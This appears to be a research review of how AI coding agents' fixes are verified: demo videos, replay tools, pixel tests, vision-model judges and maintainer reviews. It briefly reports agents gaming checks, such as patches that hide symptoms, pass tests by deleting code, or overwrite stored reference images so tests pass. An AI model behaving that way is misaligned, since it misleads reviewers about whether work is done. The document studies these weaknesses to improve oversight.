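In February 2026, Cursor gave its cloud agents the ability to record themselves testing a change. According to Cursor's *Capabilities* documentation page, each agent works in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own desktop. The agent controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can start the program, open it in a browser and try out a change before opening a pull request. It then attaches videos, screenshots and logs. A reviewer can also take over the agent's desktop and use the patched program directly.

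Warp, which makes a command-line program with built-in coding agents, describes the recording process in more detail. Warp's *Testing with Computer Use and video recordings* explains that a prompt like "verify the fix works" is usually enough to make an agent record itself. The process goes like this:

1. The agent starts recording the screen of its sandbox, an isolated machine that holds none of the user's own files.
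2. It clicks, types and scrolls through the program while Warp logs the time and position of each action.
3. It stops recording when it has finished. Warp stops the recording automatically after ten minutes or when the file reaches 1 GiB.
4. Warp cuts the stretches in which the agent was planning, idle or waiting for the network. It also adds labels for key presses and ripples to mark clicks.
5. Warp uploads the edited video.

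When the agent opens or updates a pull request, it adds the video and up to ten screenshots to the description. Warp's *Screenshots and videos in pull requests* says these are private links by default, though a team can publish the images or switch the feature off.

Both companies present the videos as a way to save reviewers time. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* says the videos make it possible to review changes quickly, and Warp says a reviewer can see that a change works without running the program. Neither company gives measurements. Nelle and Robbins report in *Cursor agents can now control their own computers* that cloud agents create more than 30% of the pull requests Cursor merges, but that figure doesn't show how many of the fixes were right or whether the videos helped anyone judge them.

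*An Empirical Study of Visual Artifacts in Pull Request Descriptions* (Hao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared 891 merged pull requests in which people had included images or videos with 1,782 similar ones in which they hadn't. The median time to merge was 18.4 hours with images or videos and 15.2 hours without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, 6.4% of reviewers' comments on the illustrated pull requests were about how the program looked or behaved on screen, against 3.3% on the others. Developers also corrected the program's appearance after review in 4.7% of the illustrated pull requests, against 1.2% of the others.

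The pictures may have helped reviewers notice visible faults, or people may attach pictures to changes that have more visible faults to find. Hao and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. They left out agents' pull requests because too few contained images or videos. They also point out that a person who attaches a screenshot has seen the change running, whereas the reviewer of an agent's pull request may be the first person to see it run.

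Agents also use screenshots to check their own work. Willison (2026), a software developer, told an agent to try out some new pages and a menu and use screenshots to check that they looked OK. The agent reported that the menu was "much cleaner" and that both pages looked good. Willison could see the same images in the app while the agent worked. If no one had been watching, the model that made the change would have been the only one to judge it, using screenshots it had chosen.

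### What a recording shows

A recording shows what one build of the program displayed on one machine after certain actions. That is enough to reveal that a patch stops the program from starting or that a new button does nothing.

A screen recording can also be enough to establish that a bug exists. Nelle and Robbins describe an agent that demonstrated a security flaw in Cursor's built-in browser. The agent copied a made-up identifier to the clipboard, opened a web page it had written and clicked a button. The page then displayed the identifier, which proved that a malicious page could read whatever the user had last copied. But a video of the same attack failing after a patch would show only that this attack no longer worked. Another page might still reach the clipboard by a different route.

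Tests of ordinary features can miss cases too. Cursor's staff asked an agent to replace a fixed label with one that reported how many errors an automatic code check had found. The agent made the label read "No linter errors" when there were none and "Found N errors" otherwise. It tested a file with several errors and a file with none. Nelle and Robbins describe the video as showing the file with none, so a viewer couldn't tell from it whether the program counted errors correctly. Neither test covered a file with exactly one error, for which a careless patch would display "Found 1 errors".

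Sometimes the video shows a slightly different version of the program from the one in the pull request. In another of Cursor's examples, an agent added links to a page hidden behind a feature flag, a switch developers use to keep unfinished features from users. The agent bypassed the flag to test the page, then restored it before submitting the patch. It also merged its work with the latest version of the project and resolved the conflicts. Developers routinely do these things, but any of them could introduce a fault after the recording. A reviewer needs to know which version of the code the video shows and whether the agent tested the final one.

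Warp's editing can hide slowness. If a patch fixes a search page but makes each search take 20 seconds, Warp may cut most of the wait because the program is waiting for the network, and the results will seem to appear almost at once. A fault that depends on timing may also not occur during the recording. If a program freezes on one run in 50, a fix that does nothing will usually produce a video with no freeze.

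The agent also chooses what to film. If it has misread an issue, it will probably demonstrate the behaviour it thought the issue requested, just as it might write a test for the wrong behaviour. The blog post *Coding Agents Gotta Attach Demo Videos*, by Forestwalk, a software company whose agents make such videos, recommends them for small changes and first attempts. Forestwalk still wants people to use the product themselves when a change is more significant.

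### A setting that never gets saved

A convincing video can accompany a useless fix. Suppose, for example, that a website sends its users reminders and lets them choose their time zone on a settings page. A user called Alice reports that when she changes hers from London to Tokyo and clicks Save, the page goes back to London. The server never writes the new value to its database, so it reads the old one from there and sends it back to the page.

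An agent patches the server to return whatever value the user just submitted. The agent then records a video of itself opening the settings, selecting Tokyo and clicking Save. The page shows Tokyo and the message "Settings saved". The reported symptom is gone, but the database still contains London, so Alice's reminders will keep arriving at the wrong time.

The viewer could discover this if the agent reloaded the page before it stopped recording, because the server would then read the time zone from the database. A short script can make the same check. This one uses Playwright, a tool for controlling web browsers from a program:

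```
page.get_by_label("Time zone").select_option("Tokyo")
page.get_by_role("button", name="Save").click()
expect(page.get_by_text("Settings saved")).to_be_visible()
expect(page.get_by_label("Time zone")).to_have_value("Tokyo")

page.reload()
expect(page.get_by_label("Time zone")).to_have_value("Tokyo")

assert saved_time_zone("alice") == "Tokyo"
```

The lines that begin with `expect` check what the page displays. The first two pass with the agent's patch, but the third, which runs after the reload, fails because the page shows London again.

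The last line is an assertion about the database, and `saved_time_zone` stands for a function that the developers would write to look up the stored value. The assertion catches a fault that a reload can miss. If the server kept recent settings only in memory, the page might show Tokyo after a reload but return to London after the server restarted. A correct value in the database doesn't guarantee that the page displays it, so a good test would check both, and perhaps also when the next reminder goes out.

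### Videos, scripts and deterministic replay

Playing a screen recording shows the same images again without running the program. If the agent didn't reload the settings page during the recording, for example, viewers can't tell from the video what would have happened if it had.

Playing back a script runs the program again. Playwright can produce a script by recording someone using a website and turning their clicks and typing into code. The person can add assertions by clicking on the parts of the page to check. The script can run on every later version of the program, so the check remains useful long after the original bug is fixed.

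One script can both record a video and check the result. Playwright's *Release notes* introduce "agentic video receipts" with an example in which an agent enters the coupon code SAVE20 in an online shop. The script records the screen, adds captions and checks that the text beside the discount contains "20%". If "20%" is missing, the script fails even if nobody watches the video. But the check covers only a few characters on the page. A shop that displayed "20%" and charged the full price would pass, as would one that displayed "120%".

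A script doesn't recreate the original run exactly, because the clock, the network and the stored data may have changed. It may also fail on a correct patch. If a developer renames the Save button "Apply", the settings script can't find the button and fails, even though the page works.

Deterministic replay is much more exact. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a free tool called rr that uses it. A processor that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs will nearly always do the same thing, so rr logs everything that could vary from run to run while a program runs. The log consists mostly of the results of system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like read a file or send data over a network. It also records exactly when outside events interrupted the program.

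During the replay, rr runs the program's instructions again, but when the program makes a system call, such as opening a file, rr supplies the logged result instead of repeating the operation. The program goes through the same steps, with almost exactly the same contents in memory, so it hits the same bug. A developer who has recorded a rare crash once can study it as many times as necessary. For programs that do little work in parallel, recording and replaying take less than twice as long as a normal run.

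| | What runs again | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Nothing | Only what appeared on screen |
| Script of clicks | The program, with whatever data and conditions exist now | Anything the script asserts, on any version that still has the same controls |
| Deterministic replay | The program's own instructions, with the logged inputs | Anything in the program's memory during the original run |

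### Replaying an old log on a patched program

A log recorded during a failure contains answers only to the requests that the faulty program made. If the patched program makes different requests, the log has no answers for them. This limits replaying the log with the patched program, which would otherwise be useful because it reuses the user's exact inputs and nobody has to recreate the conditions.

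In the settings example, the faulty server never sent the database a request to save Tokyo, so its log contains no response to one. A correct patch adds that request, but the replay tool has no recorded response to return. If the tool then stops with an error, it rejects the patch because of the change that fixes the bug.

Honarmand and Torrellas (2014), in *Replay Debugging*, explain that even adding a line to print a value can change which system calls the program makes or where it keeps its data, and the program may then follow a different path from the one in the log. They avoid this by leaving the original program unchanged and keeping the debugging code separate. That works for investigating a bug, but not for testing a patch, which has to change the program.

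*Transparent Mutable Replay for Multicore Debugging and Patch Validation* (Viennot, Nair and Nieh, 2013) describes DORA, a system meant to make old logs usable with a patched program. When the patched program makes a call that doesn't match the next entry in the log, the patch may have added that call or removed some others. If the call was added, DORA carries it out and keeps its place in the log. If calls were removed, DORA skips ahead to a matching entry. It scores each possible run by subtracting three points for a match and adding one for each call added or skipped, then continues with the run that has the lowest score.

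Viennot and colleagues used DORA to record attacks on several widely used programs, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database, and replayed them on patched versions to confirm that the patches worked. Some of the patches changed more than 400 lines. DORA also replayed ordinary workloads through 15 upgrades of Apache and another program, Redis. It couldn't replay a workload recorded with Apache 2.2.18 because the next version arranged its shared memory too differently.

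A patch that works properly can also cause a mismatch. Viennot and colleagues give the example of an attack that adds an entry to a MySQL database. MySQL numbers its entries, so the extra one raises every later number by one. A patch that blocks the attack prevents the extra entry, and the later numbers no longer match those in the log. DORA can't find a good replay here because it can't determine that the new numbers are right. Honarmand and Torrellas point out that DORA also doesn't guarantee an exact replay, so a bug that depends on precise timing may disappear for reasons unrelated to the patch.

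Developers use a more limited kind of replay today. Temporal, a system for running long business processes called workflows, keeps a history of each workflow's steps. Its *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* recommends running new code against recent histories before releasing it. The replay produces an error if the new code is incompatible with a history. A replay without errors shows that workflows already under way can continue with the new code, but not that the new code fixes a bug.

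### Turning a bug video back into actions

Users often report bugs with a video, and developers then have to work out what the user did. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ViBR*, automated this for Android apps. Their tool, published in July 2026, takes an ordinary screen recording and repeats the actions on another phone:

1. It compares each frame with the one before to find where one action ends and the next begins. A tap usually changes the screen suddenly, while scrolling changes it gradually. To recognise typing, the tool looks for an on-screen keyboard by searching the image for strings such as "qwert".
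2. For each action, it gives a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, the frames from before and after. The model picks out the part of the screen that the user probably touched.
3. It shows the model the current screen of the test phone and asks whether the same action is possible there. The two screens may look quite different if, for example, one phone uses a dark theme or another language.
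4. If the answer is yes, the model works out the action and the tool performs it. Otherwise, the model chooses an action that should bring the phone closer to the screen in the recording.

Feng and colleagues tested ViBR on 44 recordings, with GPT-4o as the model. It reproduced 72.0% of the bugs, averaged over three attempts, and took about five minutes for each. The best earlier tool, GIFdroid, reproduced 54.5%. A tool that used only written bug reports reproduced 41.4%, partly because the reports left out steps or didn't make clear which of several identical buttons to press.

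The 72% applies to bugs fairly well suited to the method. Feng and colleagues started with 75 recordings and kept the 38 whose bugs they could still reproduce by hand, then added six newer ones. They dropped bugs that needed an unavailable version of the app or a private account, along with some that produced no visible sign of failure, such as an error message. ViBR sometimes failed when it couldn't read an input, such as a PIN shown as asterisks. It also had trouble when a tap led to a screen with no obvious connection to the previous one.

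### Filming before and after

ViBR reproduces bugs and doesn't judge patches, but a team could use it as part of such a check. The team would first have to confirm that ViBR could reproduce the bug in the unpatched app. Running it only on the patched app would be misleading. If the bug didn't appear, the patch might have fixed it, or ViBR might have pressed the wrong button, as it presumably would have done in the unpatched app too.

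A video that shows only the fixed program, such as a clip of a menu in the right place, doesn't show that anything was wrong before. Hao and colleagues found that only 6.8% of the videos and 15.9% of the images in people's pull requests showed the program before the change. They recommend that agents record both states, since an agent can easily run the old version as well as the new one.

Two such recordings could work like a fail-to-pass test. The harness would build the old version, load a fixed set of data and carry out the steps in the bug report. If the bug didn't appear, the check would stop without a verdict. Otherwise, the harness would build the patched version from the exact code in the pull request, restore the same data and repeat the steps. The patch would pass only if the second recording showed the result requested in the issue.

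That last condition is stricter than requiring the bug to disappear. A patch that removed the faulty menu would make the bug impossible to reproduce, much as GenProg's patches passed tests by deleting code. Someone therefore has to state the expected result in advance, and a person, a model or an assertion has to compare it with the recording.

When a user reports a bug in Warp's own software, an agent tries to reproduce it on video before anyone reviews a contribution that claims to fix it. In one report, pressing Ctrl+C should have deselected a block of text and returned the cursor to the command line, but the block stayed selected. Warp argues that a reproduction video is unambiguous because it "either shows the bug or it doesn't". That is reasonable for the faulty version, but a video of the patched version without the bug is good evidence only if the agent followed the same steps under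 the same conditions.

In another of Warp's examples, an agent added an optional feature that gives each new group of tabs its own colour, and filmed the program with the option off and then on. Both parts of the video show the patched version, so it isn't a recording of the program before and after the patch. The video demonstrates the new option well, but a viewer can't tell whether the patched program with the option off behaves exactly as the old version did.

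Even a proper pair of recordings can lead a reviewer to accept a bad fix. In the invented settings example, the first recording would show the page returning to London after a click on Save, and the second would show it staying on Tokyo. The agent's patch would pass because the steps in Alice's report don't include reloading the page.

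## Judging a fix by how the output looks

After a harness has recorded the patched program's display, a person or a computer still has to judge whether the menu or chart looks right. A computer can compare the new image with a stored one, pixel by pixel. A vision-language model can also judge the image. Researchers have measured how often these models' judgments match people's, and how many more bugs a repair system fixes when it receives images of the result.

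### Counting the pixels that changed

A typical pixel comparison has four steps:

1. The harness renders the page or chart, which means that it runs the code and captures the resulting image.
2. It compares each pixel with the pixel in the same position in a stored image.
3. It counts the pixels whose colours differ by more than a set amount.
4. It fails the test if those pixels make up more than a set share of the image, called the tolerance.

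Step 3 needs a way to measure how far apart two colours are. Screens mix each colour from red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A common measure treats the three values as coordinates and takes the straight-line distance between them:

*d* = √((*r*₁ − *r*₂)² + (*g*₁ − *g*₂)² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²)

*Coding with Eyes* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this distance to check the colours of buttons and other components, and accepts any distance below 80. Bright red (255, 0, 0) therefore matches a darker red (180, 0, 0), because the distance between them is 75.

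The tolerance in step 4 causes more trouble. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 2,073,600 pixels, so a tolerance of 0.1% lets 2,073 of them differ. Suppose a patch to a charting library drops a minus sign, so that −5 becomes 5. A minus sign 8 pixels wide and 2 pixels tall covers only 16 pixels, so the chart could lose more than 100 minus signs and still pass.

Harmless changes can be much larger. Computers soften the edges of letters with pixels of in-between colours, and the exact shades depend on the operating system and its settings. If a difference in this font smoothing changes 1% of the pixels, the test fails even though nobody would notice.

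| Change | Pixels that differ | Share of the screen | Result with a 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus sign disappears | 16 | 0.0008% | Pass |
| An icon of 45 by 45 pixels disappears | 2,025 | 0.098% | Pass |
| Font smoothing changes | 20,736 | 1% | Fail |

No tolerance can catch the missing minus sign and also ignore the font smoothing, because the smoothing changes about 1,300 times as many pixels. A team can avoid most harmless changes by rendering every image in the same container with the same fonts. It can then use a much lower tolerance, or compare only part of the screen. In a crop of 40 by 20 pixels around the number, the 16 missing pixels are 2% of the image, and the test fails as it should. To choose that crop, though, someone has to know in advance that the number is worth checking.

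### Who approves the stored image

*An Empirical Study of Bugs in Data Visualization Libraries* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined 564 bugs in five charting libraries, including Matplotlib. Developers added or changed tests as part of the fix for 359 of the bugs. Only 65 of those fixes (18%) had tests that compared the output with a stored image. Another 118 had tests that checked the value of some graphic property, and 98 had tests that checked only that the program ran without crashing.

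The stored image usually comes from the fixed version of the library. A developer looks at it, decides it is right and saves it with the test. If the developer overlooks a fault in the image, later versions will pass the test as long as they reproduce the fault, and a patch that corrects it will fail.

That failure should make someone look at the image again. But testing tools usually have a command that replaces the stored images with new ones, and a coding agent trying to make the tests pass could run it. A team can guard against this by having a person approve every change to a stored image, much as Woodcock and colleagues kept their model from editing the theorem it had to prove.

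Developers sometimes avoid stored images by drawing the same figure in two ways and checking that the results match. Lu and colleagues found this in 15 of the 359 fixes. One Matplotlib test draws a line from values that already include a shift of 2,000, then draws it from the unshifted values and uses Matplotlib to shift it by 2,000. This is a metamorphic relation with the same weakness as the one for Django's usernames, since both figures can be wrong in the same way.

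### Asking a model which page is better

A vision-language model can judge output without a stored image, and it can in principle distinguish a harmless change in font smoothing from a missing minus sign. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge web pages, using 654 pairs of pages. For each pair, two models each wrote a page in response to the same request, such as "build a book review page". Experts tried out the working pages and decided which of the two was better, or that they were equally good.

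In a trial on 100 pairs, two of the experts reached the same verdict only 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 92% on a set of 50 pairs when they had a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the request, the look of the page and its behaviour. Li and colleagues therefore used checklists for the final labels.

Each model then received the request, the code of both pages and a screenshot of each page as it first appeared. The best model, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70.3% of the pairs, and other strong models also levelled off at around 70%. People who made the same comparisons agreed with the experts 84.6% of the time. A judge that always chose the second page would have scored 42%.

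| What GPT-4.1 saw | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Screenshots only | 60.6% |
| Code only | 69.6% |
| Both | 70.3% |

Adding the screenshots to the code improved GPT-4.1's score by less than one point and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.6 points. Both models did far better with code alone than with screenshots alone. The screenshots showed only the opening view of each page, so a model that relied on them couldn't tell whether the buttons worked.

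Li and colleagues trace many of the errors to three weaknesses. One is that models often fail to recognise that two implementations are equivalent. For example, one page was supposed to have a row of stars for grading a "Demonstration", but the row was labelled "Presentation". The instructions told the judges to accept different wording if the feature was equivalent. People accepted the row, but the models rejected it. A judge that did this to a bug fix would produce a false rejection, like the Django test that required one wording of a warning.

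Models also struggle to tell whether a feature works. On a separate set of 502 checks, an agent that clicked through the pages and GPT-4.1, which only read the code, each got about three-quarters right. The agent wrongly rejected about 30% of the working features, often because it had failed to operate the page. GPT-4.1 rejected 10% of them, but 28% of the features it accepted didn't work, compared with 18% for the agent.

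The remaining weakness is position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two pages, GPT-4.1 changed its answer for about one in six pairs, despite instructions to ignore the order.

The models in this study date from 2025, and newer ones may agree with the experts more often. The study was also about which of two new pages people would prefer, whereas checking a patch is the narrower task of deciding whether one particular fault is gone. Some of the evidence on how well models spot individual faults comes from charts and browsers.

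### Wrong charts and mismatched browsers

Lu and colleagues showed GPT-4o 100 charts with faults caused by real bugs and asked whether anything was wrong. They asked three times about each chart and used the majority answer. GPT-4o found 40 of the faults from the image alone. When it also had the code that drew the chart, it found only 29, perhaps because comparing the two made it miss obvious flaws. When the researchers added a hint from the bug report, such as "Focus on the colorbar", it found 57.

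The hint makes the task artificial for anyone searching for unknown bugs, but someone checking a patch already has the bug report. The 57% is therefore probably the closest of the three figures to that situation, and it still means GPT-4o missed 43 of the 100 faults.

All 100 charts were wrong, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that called every chart wrong would have scored 100%. Also, GPT-4o was released in 2024, and current models may detect much more. *ScreenProof*, a benchmark published in November 2026, is better suited to testing them because 607 of its 2,765 screenshots have no fault, and a judge that reports faults everywhere would do badly on those.

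A model may find a fault more easily if it has something to compare the image with. Grewal, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *XBIDetective*, worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to look for websites that Firefox and Chrome display differently. Such a difference can be a sign of a bug in one of the browsers. Their tool works as follows:

1. It opens the website in each browser, takes five screenshots one second apart and lays them over one another, so that moving parts look blurred or doubled.
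2. A vision-language model looks for advertisements in the two combined images.
3. The model looks for other parts that change by themselves, such as videos and live news.
4. The model compares the two images, ignoring what it found in steps 2 and 3, and rates the seriousness of any difference.

The researchers checked the screenshots by hand and found 243 websites with a real difference and 538 without one. A version of Gemini 2.0 Flash that they had trained further on 88 examples gave the right rating 79% of the time, but a tool that always answered "no difference" would be right for 69% of those 781 websites. A version that reasoned before answering scored 77%, but it missed the difference on 121 of the 243 websites that had one.

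Many of the mistakes were ones a person would notice at once. The further-trained version missed 31 differences in pop-ups, 13 in fonts and eight images that had failed to load. The tool deliberately ignores advertisements and moving parts, so it also misses any fault inside them, but it did worse without these exclusions. When the reasoning version didn't look for advertisements first, its accuracy fell from 77% to 68%, mostly because of false alarms.

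Checking a patch should be somewhat easier, because the two images come from two versions of the same program. Grewal and colleagues compared two versions of Firefox and reported fewer errors of both kinds. The screenshots matched better in size and shape, and fewer websites blocked the tool.

### Bugs that users report with pictures

*SWE-bench Multimodal* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) extends SWE-bench to programs with visual output. It has 617 tasks from 17 JavaScript libraries for things like charts, maps and web page components, and each task has at least one image in the issue or the tests. Like SWE-bench, it uses the developers' hidden tests to evaluate patches.

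Some of those tests compare pixels. *Seeing is Fixing* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the charting library Chart.js and the map library OpenLayers often rely on them. In one Chart.js issue, the bottom corners of bars with a value of zero were square when they should have been round. Several people proposed fixes, each of which drew the bars slightly differently. A pixel test based on one fix could reject the others, even if users would have been happy with any of them.

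Huang and colleagues built a repair system, GUIRepair, that looks at the result of each patch before choosing one:

1. A model reads the issue and the project's documentation, then writes a small program that reproduces the fault.
2. The model writes up to 40 candidate patches.
3. The researchers render the small program with the original library and again with each patched version.
4. GUIRepair discards any patch whose image is identical to the faulty one.
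5. The model looks at the remaining images one at a time and submits the first patch that appears to fix the issue.

One of the bugs was in Prism, which colours code to make it easier to read. Prism failed to colour a piece of text when a comment followed on the same line. One candidate patch switched the colouring off altogether, while another restored the missing colour. Both changed the image, so both passed step 4, but the model correctly chose the second. The first patch resembles GenProg's deletions, and its damage was clearly visible in the image.

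With GPT-4o, GUIRepair produced these results on the 517 tasks that make up the benchmark's main test set:

| Version of GUIRepair | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|
| Basic version | 136 (26.3%) |
| Basic version that also reproduces the bug | 146 (28.2%) |
| Basic version that also chooses patches by their images | 148 (28.6%) |
| Both additions | 157 (30.4%) |

Choosing patches by their images therefore helped the basic version solve 12 more tasks. But without its own code to reproduce the bug, GUIRepair could use this method only when the issue included such code, as about 17% of issues (roughly 90 tasks) did. Huang and colleagues didn't compare this method with other ways of choosing among the same patches, such as running tests written by the model. They also had to set up each project by hand.

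The basic version resolved 136 tasks and the full version 157, but the results differed greatly between projects. Both versions resolved 76 of the 79 OpenLayers tasks, so the additions didn't raise the total there. In the other projects, the number of resolved tasks rose from 60 to 81 out of 438. An older agent that resolved only 63 tasks in the whole benchmark resolved 41 of the OpenLayers tasks. Those bugs may be easy to fix, or their tests may be lenient.

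*VisualRepair* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) focuses on the pictures in the issue. It picks out the most informative frames of an animation, reads any text in the image and crops away blank areas. It then marks the regions where the fault might be and zooms in and out on each. With OpenAI's o3 model, it resolved 196 of the 517 tasks (37.9%), while GUIRepair resolved 186 with the same model. Without the new image-handling features, VisualRepair resolved 151.

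Most of that 45-task gain probably comes from understanding the bug better, not from judging the patch better, because the new features work mainly on the user's picture. VisualRepair chooses among its patches much as GUIRepair does. One difference is that VisualRepair discards a patch if the result is identical to the picture in the issue, whereas GUIRepair compares the result with its own rendering of the bug. A user's screenshot will rarely match a fresh rendering exactly, so VisualRepair's filter may let through patches that change nothing.

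Xiao and colleagues also found that generating more patches didn't always help. On a sample of 100 tasks, the system resolved 37 when choosing from ten patches and 33 when choosing from 13. The difference could be due to chance, but they suspect that a larger pool makes it harder for the model to pick a good patch.

### Letting an agent see its own program

GUIRepair looks at finished patches and picks one. An agent can also look at its program while still writing it and fix the problems it sees. Liu and colleagues tested this in April 2026 with 984 tasks based on real desktop programs. The agent had to write each program from screenshots and written instructions, so it was fixing its own bugs.

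In this system, one agent plans, another opens the program and clicks through it, and a third edits the code. Afterwards, a script clicks buttons, types text and checks that the right components and colours appear, while a separate image model scores the layout. The program succeeds only if it passes every check.

| How Gemini 3 Flash worked | Programs that passed every check | Average cost per task |
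|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with no debugging | 21.7% | $0.01 |
| Debugging with text output only | 24.8% | $0.14 |
| Debugging by looking at and using the program | 27.6% | $0.20 |
| The same, with screenshots of each fault for the agent that edits the code | 28.3% | $0.21 |

Almost half of the improvement came from having any kind of debugging. Letting the agent look at the program and use it added 2.9 percentage points over text alone. GUIRepair gained a similar amount, 2.3 points, by choosing patches based on their images. Once one agent had described a fault in words, also showing the other agent a screenshot of it made little difference.

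The text-only version couldn't operate the program, so some of the gain may come from being able to click through it rather than from seeing the output. The checks also cover colours and layout, which favours an agent that can see them. Visual feedback would probably help less in a project where most bugs are in calculations or stored data.

### Faults that a picture doesn't reveal

As in the settings example, a page can look right when the program behind it is wrong. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models copy 103 web pages from screenshots, and many of the copies looked roughly right but didn't work. The top models' copies scored between 0.71 and 0.79 for visual similarity, but their success rates when an agent tried to use them were only 0.23 to 0.52. The two scales measure different things, so the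 size of the gap means little.

Other faults are visible but so small that a model can easily miss them. GPT-4o missed chart bugs such as slightly misplaced labels and minus signs that appeared as dashes. Zooming in can help if the system can locate the fault. In one of its failures, VisualRepair couldn't find the faulty area in a very long screenshot.

A fault can also appear and disappear between two frames. *How Far Can VLMs Go for Visual Bug Detection?* (Lu, Senchenko and colleagues, 2026) used 19,738 frames from 41 hours of video game footage, an average of one frame every 7.5 seconds. If the frames were evenly spaced, a flicker that lasted half a second would have about a 1 in 15 chance of appearing in any of them. Keeping more frames takes more compute and gives the model more to sort through. VisualRepair reduced one animation from 89 frames to four and still found the bug. But when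 Xiao and colleagues made it discard frames more aggressively, it resolved 32 of 50 sampled tasks with animations, down from at least 36.

Some faults affect only a program's sound. A patch might stop a video player from freezing but also mute it, or a messaging program might play its alert twice. A model that receives only images can't detect either fault, so the harness would have to record the sound or check what the program sent to the speakers.

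The hardest faults to catch are visible in the output, but only someone who knows the right answer will recognise them. A bug in the charting library ggplot2 gave the wrong colours to some of the hexagons in a chart of 53,940 diamonds by price and weight. The chart looked normal, but it could have led a jeweller to stock the wrong diamonds. Similarly, nothing in a screenshot of SciPy's wrong entropy value would show that the number was wrong. To catch such faults, a model would need to compare the output with the data, the correct result or a trusted older version.

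*ScreenProof* deals with part of this problem by including faults that are visible from the page alone. If one button in a row has a different style from its neighbours, a judge can see that something is wrong without knowing the intended design. Comparing parts of the page doesn't help with a chart whose hexagons are all neatly drawn in the wrong colours.

### Faults that only a picture reveals

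Despite these gaps, a visual check can catch faults that tests of the code miss. Suppose a patch makes the text on a white payment button white as well. A test that checks for the label "Pay now" still passes, and so does a script that clicks the button and checks that the payment went through. But customers see an empty white box. A developer could write a test for the contrast between the two colours, but would probably think of it only after seeing this happen.

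Such faults are common in some projects. Lu and colleagues found that 225 of the 564 charting bugs (40%) produced a wrong or inaccurate chart, the most common symptom. Without seeing the data, the code or a correct version, GPT-4o found 40 of the 100 such bugs it examined, all of which a check for crashes alone would have missed.

Bug reports also often include pictures. Huang and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-bench Multimodal that text alone couldn't fully describe 80% of the visual symptoms. In one of the benchmark's issues, a calendar opened underneath a dialog box, so users couldn't reach the dates. An assertion that the calendar had opened would pass on the faulty version, but a screenshot shows the problem. A screenshot of the patched version can show that the calendar is now on top, but someone has to click a date to check that users can choose one.

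## Review by human maintainers

Clicking a date in the repaired calendar shows whether the fix works, but a maintainer also cares how it works. A patch could bring the calendar to the front by giving it the highest place in the browser's drawing order. Users could choose dates again, but the calendar would also cover any error message that appeared while it was open. A maintainer could spot this by reading the code. Maintainers have to look after the patches they merge, and they reject many patches that pass the tests. In one study they also rejected patches that their own projects had merged years earlier, so their verdicts need checking too.

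### What maintainers look for

Tests rarely show whether a patch removes the cause of a bug. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes this problem in Apache DataFusion, an open-source tool for querying data. Lamb still sees a lot of AI-written code that runs properly but addresses the wrong problem, addresses a problem that no user has, or only hides a symptom. The agent's patch in the invented time-zone example hid a symptom. A maintainer who knew that the settings page reads its values from the database would have noticed that the patch never writes to the database.

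A patch also has to fit the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a C++ program that printed warnings from many places. Its maintainer wanted a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, to print them all. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed only the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output, as the old code had done.

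Users see the same text either way, so neither a test of the output nor a video attached to the pull request would reveal the difference. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file, then with Opus 4.8's patch the file would contain only the first line of each long warning. The maintainer treated this as a reason to refuse the patch.

Maintainers may also know which distant parts of a project depend on the code a patch changes. For example, a maintainer who remembered Django's session decoder might have caught the patch that passed SWE-bench's tests but broke the decoder.

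Someone will have to read and edit the code later. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published an agent-written function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji that the computer stores as several characters. The function counts the symbols by adding one to another number, so the count is always at least one. It then checks whether the count is zero. This check is never true and cannot make a test fail, but the next person to edit the function will have to work out whether it is there for a reason.

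### A blind review of 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from pytest, to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and the researchers used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

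The review worked like this:

1. The researchers uploaded each patch to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time of the issue. They removed any scratch files that the agent had left behind.
2. A maintainer reviewed the patch on GitHub without being told whether a person or a model had written it. Different patches for the same issue arrived in separate rounds.
3. The maintainer either accepted the patch or asked for changes and gave the main reason. The maintainer also rated how far the patch had got towards something the project could merge, from 0 to 100%.

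The researchers mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 32 of them, or 68%. They rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the ones they rejected must have been close.

If maintainers refuse a third of the patches that their projects once accepted, it would be unfair to expect a model to reach 100%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by the human one:

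adjusted score = (share of the model's patches accepted) ÷ (share of human patches accepted)

In the paper's example, a model whose patches the maintainers accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. The test scores are not adjusted, because all the human patches pass the tests. The researchers also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests.

The models' test scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted scores from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. (The true figure is usually within two standard errors of an estimate.) Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the average model scored about 58% on the tests and 23% with the maintainers. The adjustment raises the maintainer score to about a third. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches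 that pass the tests.

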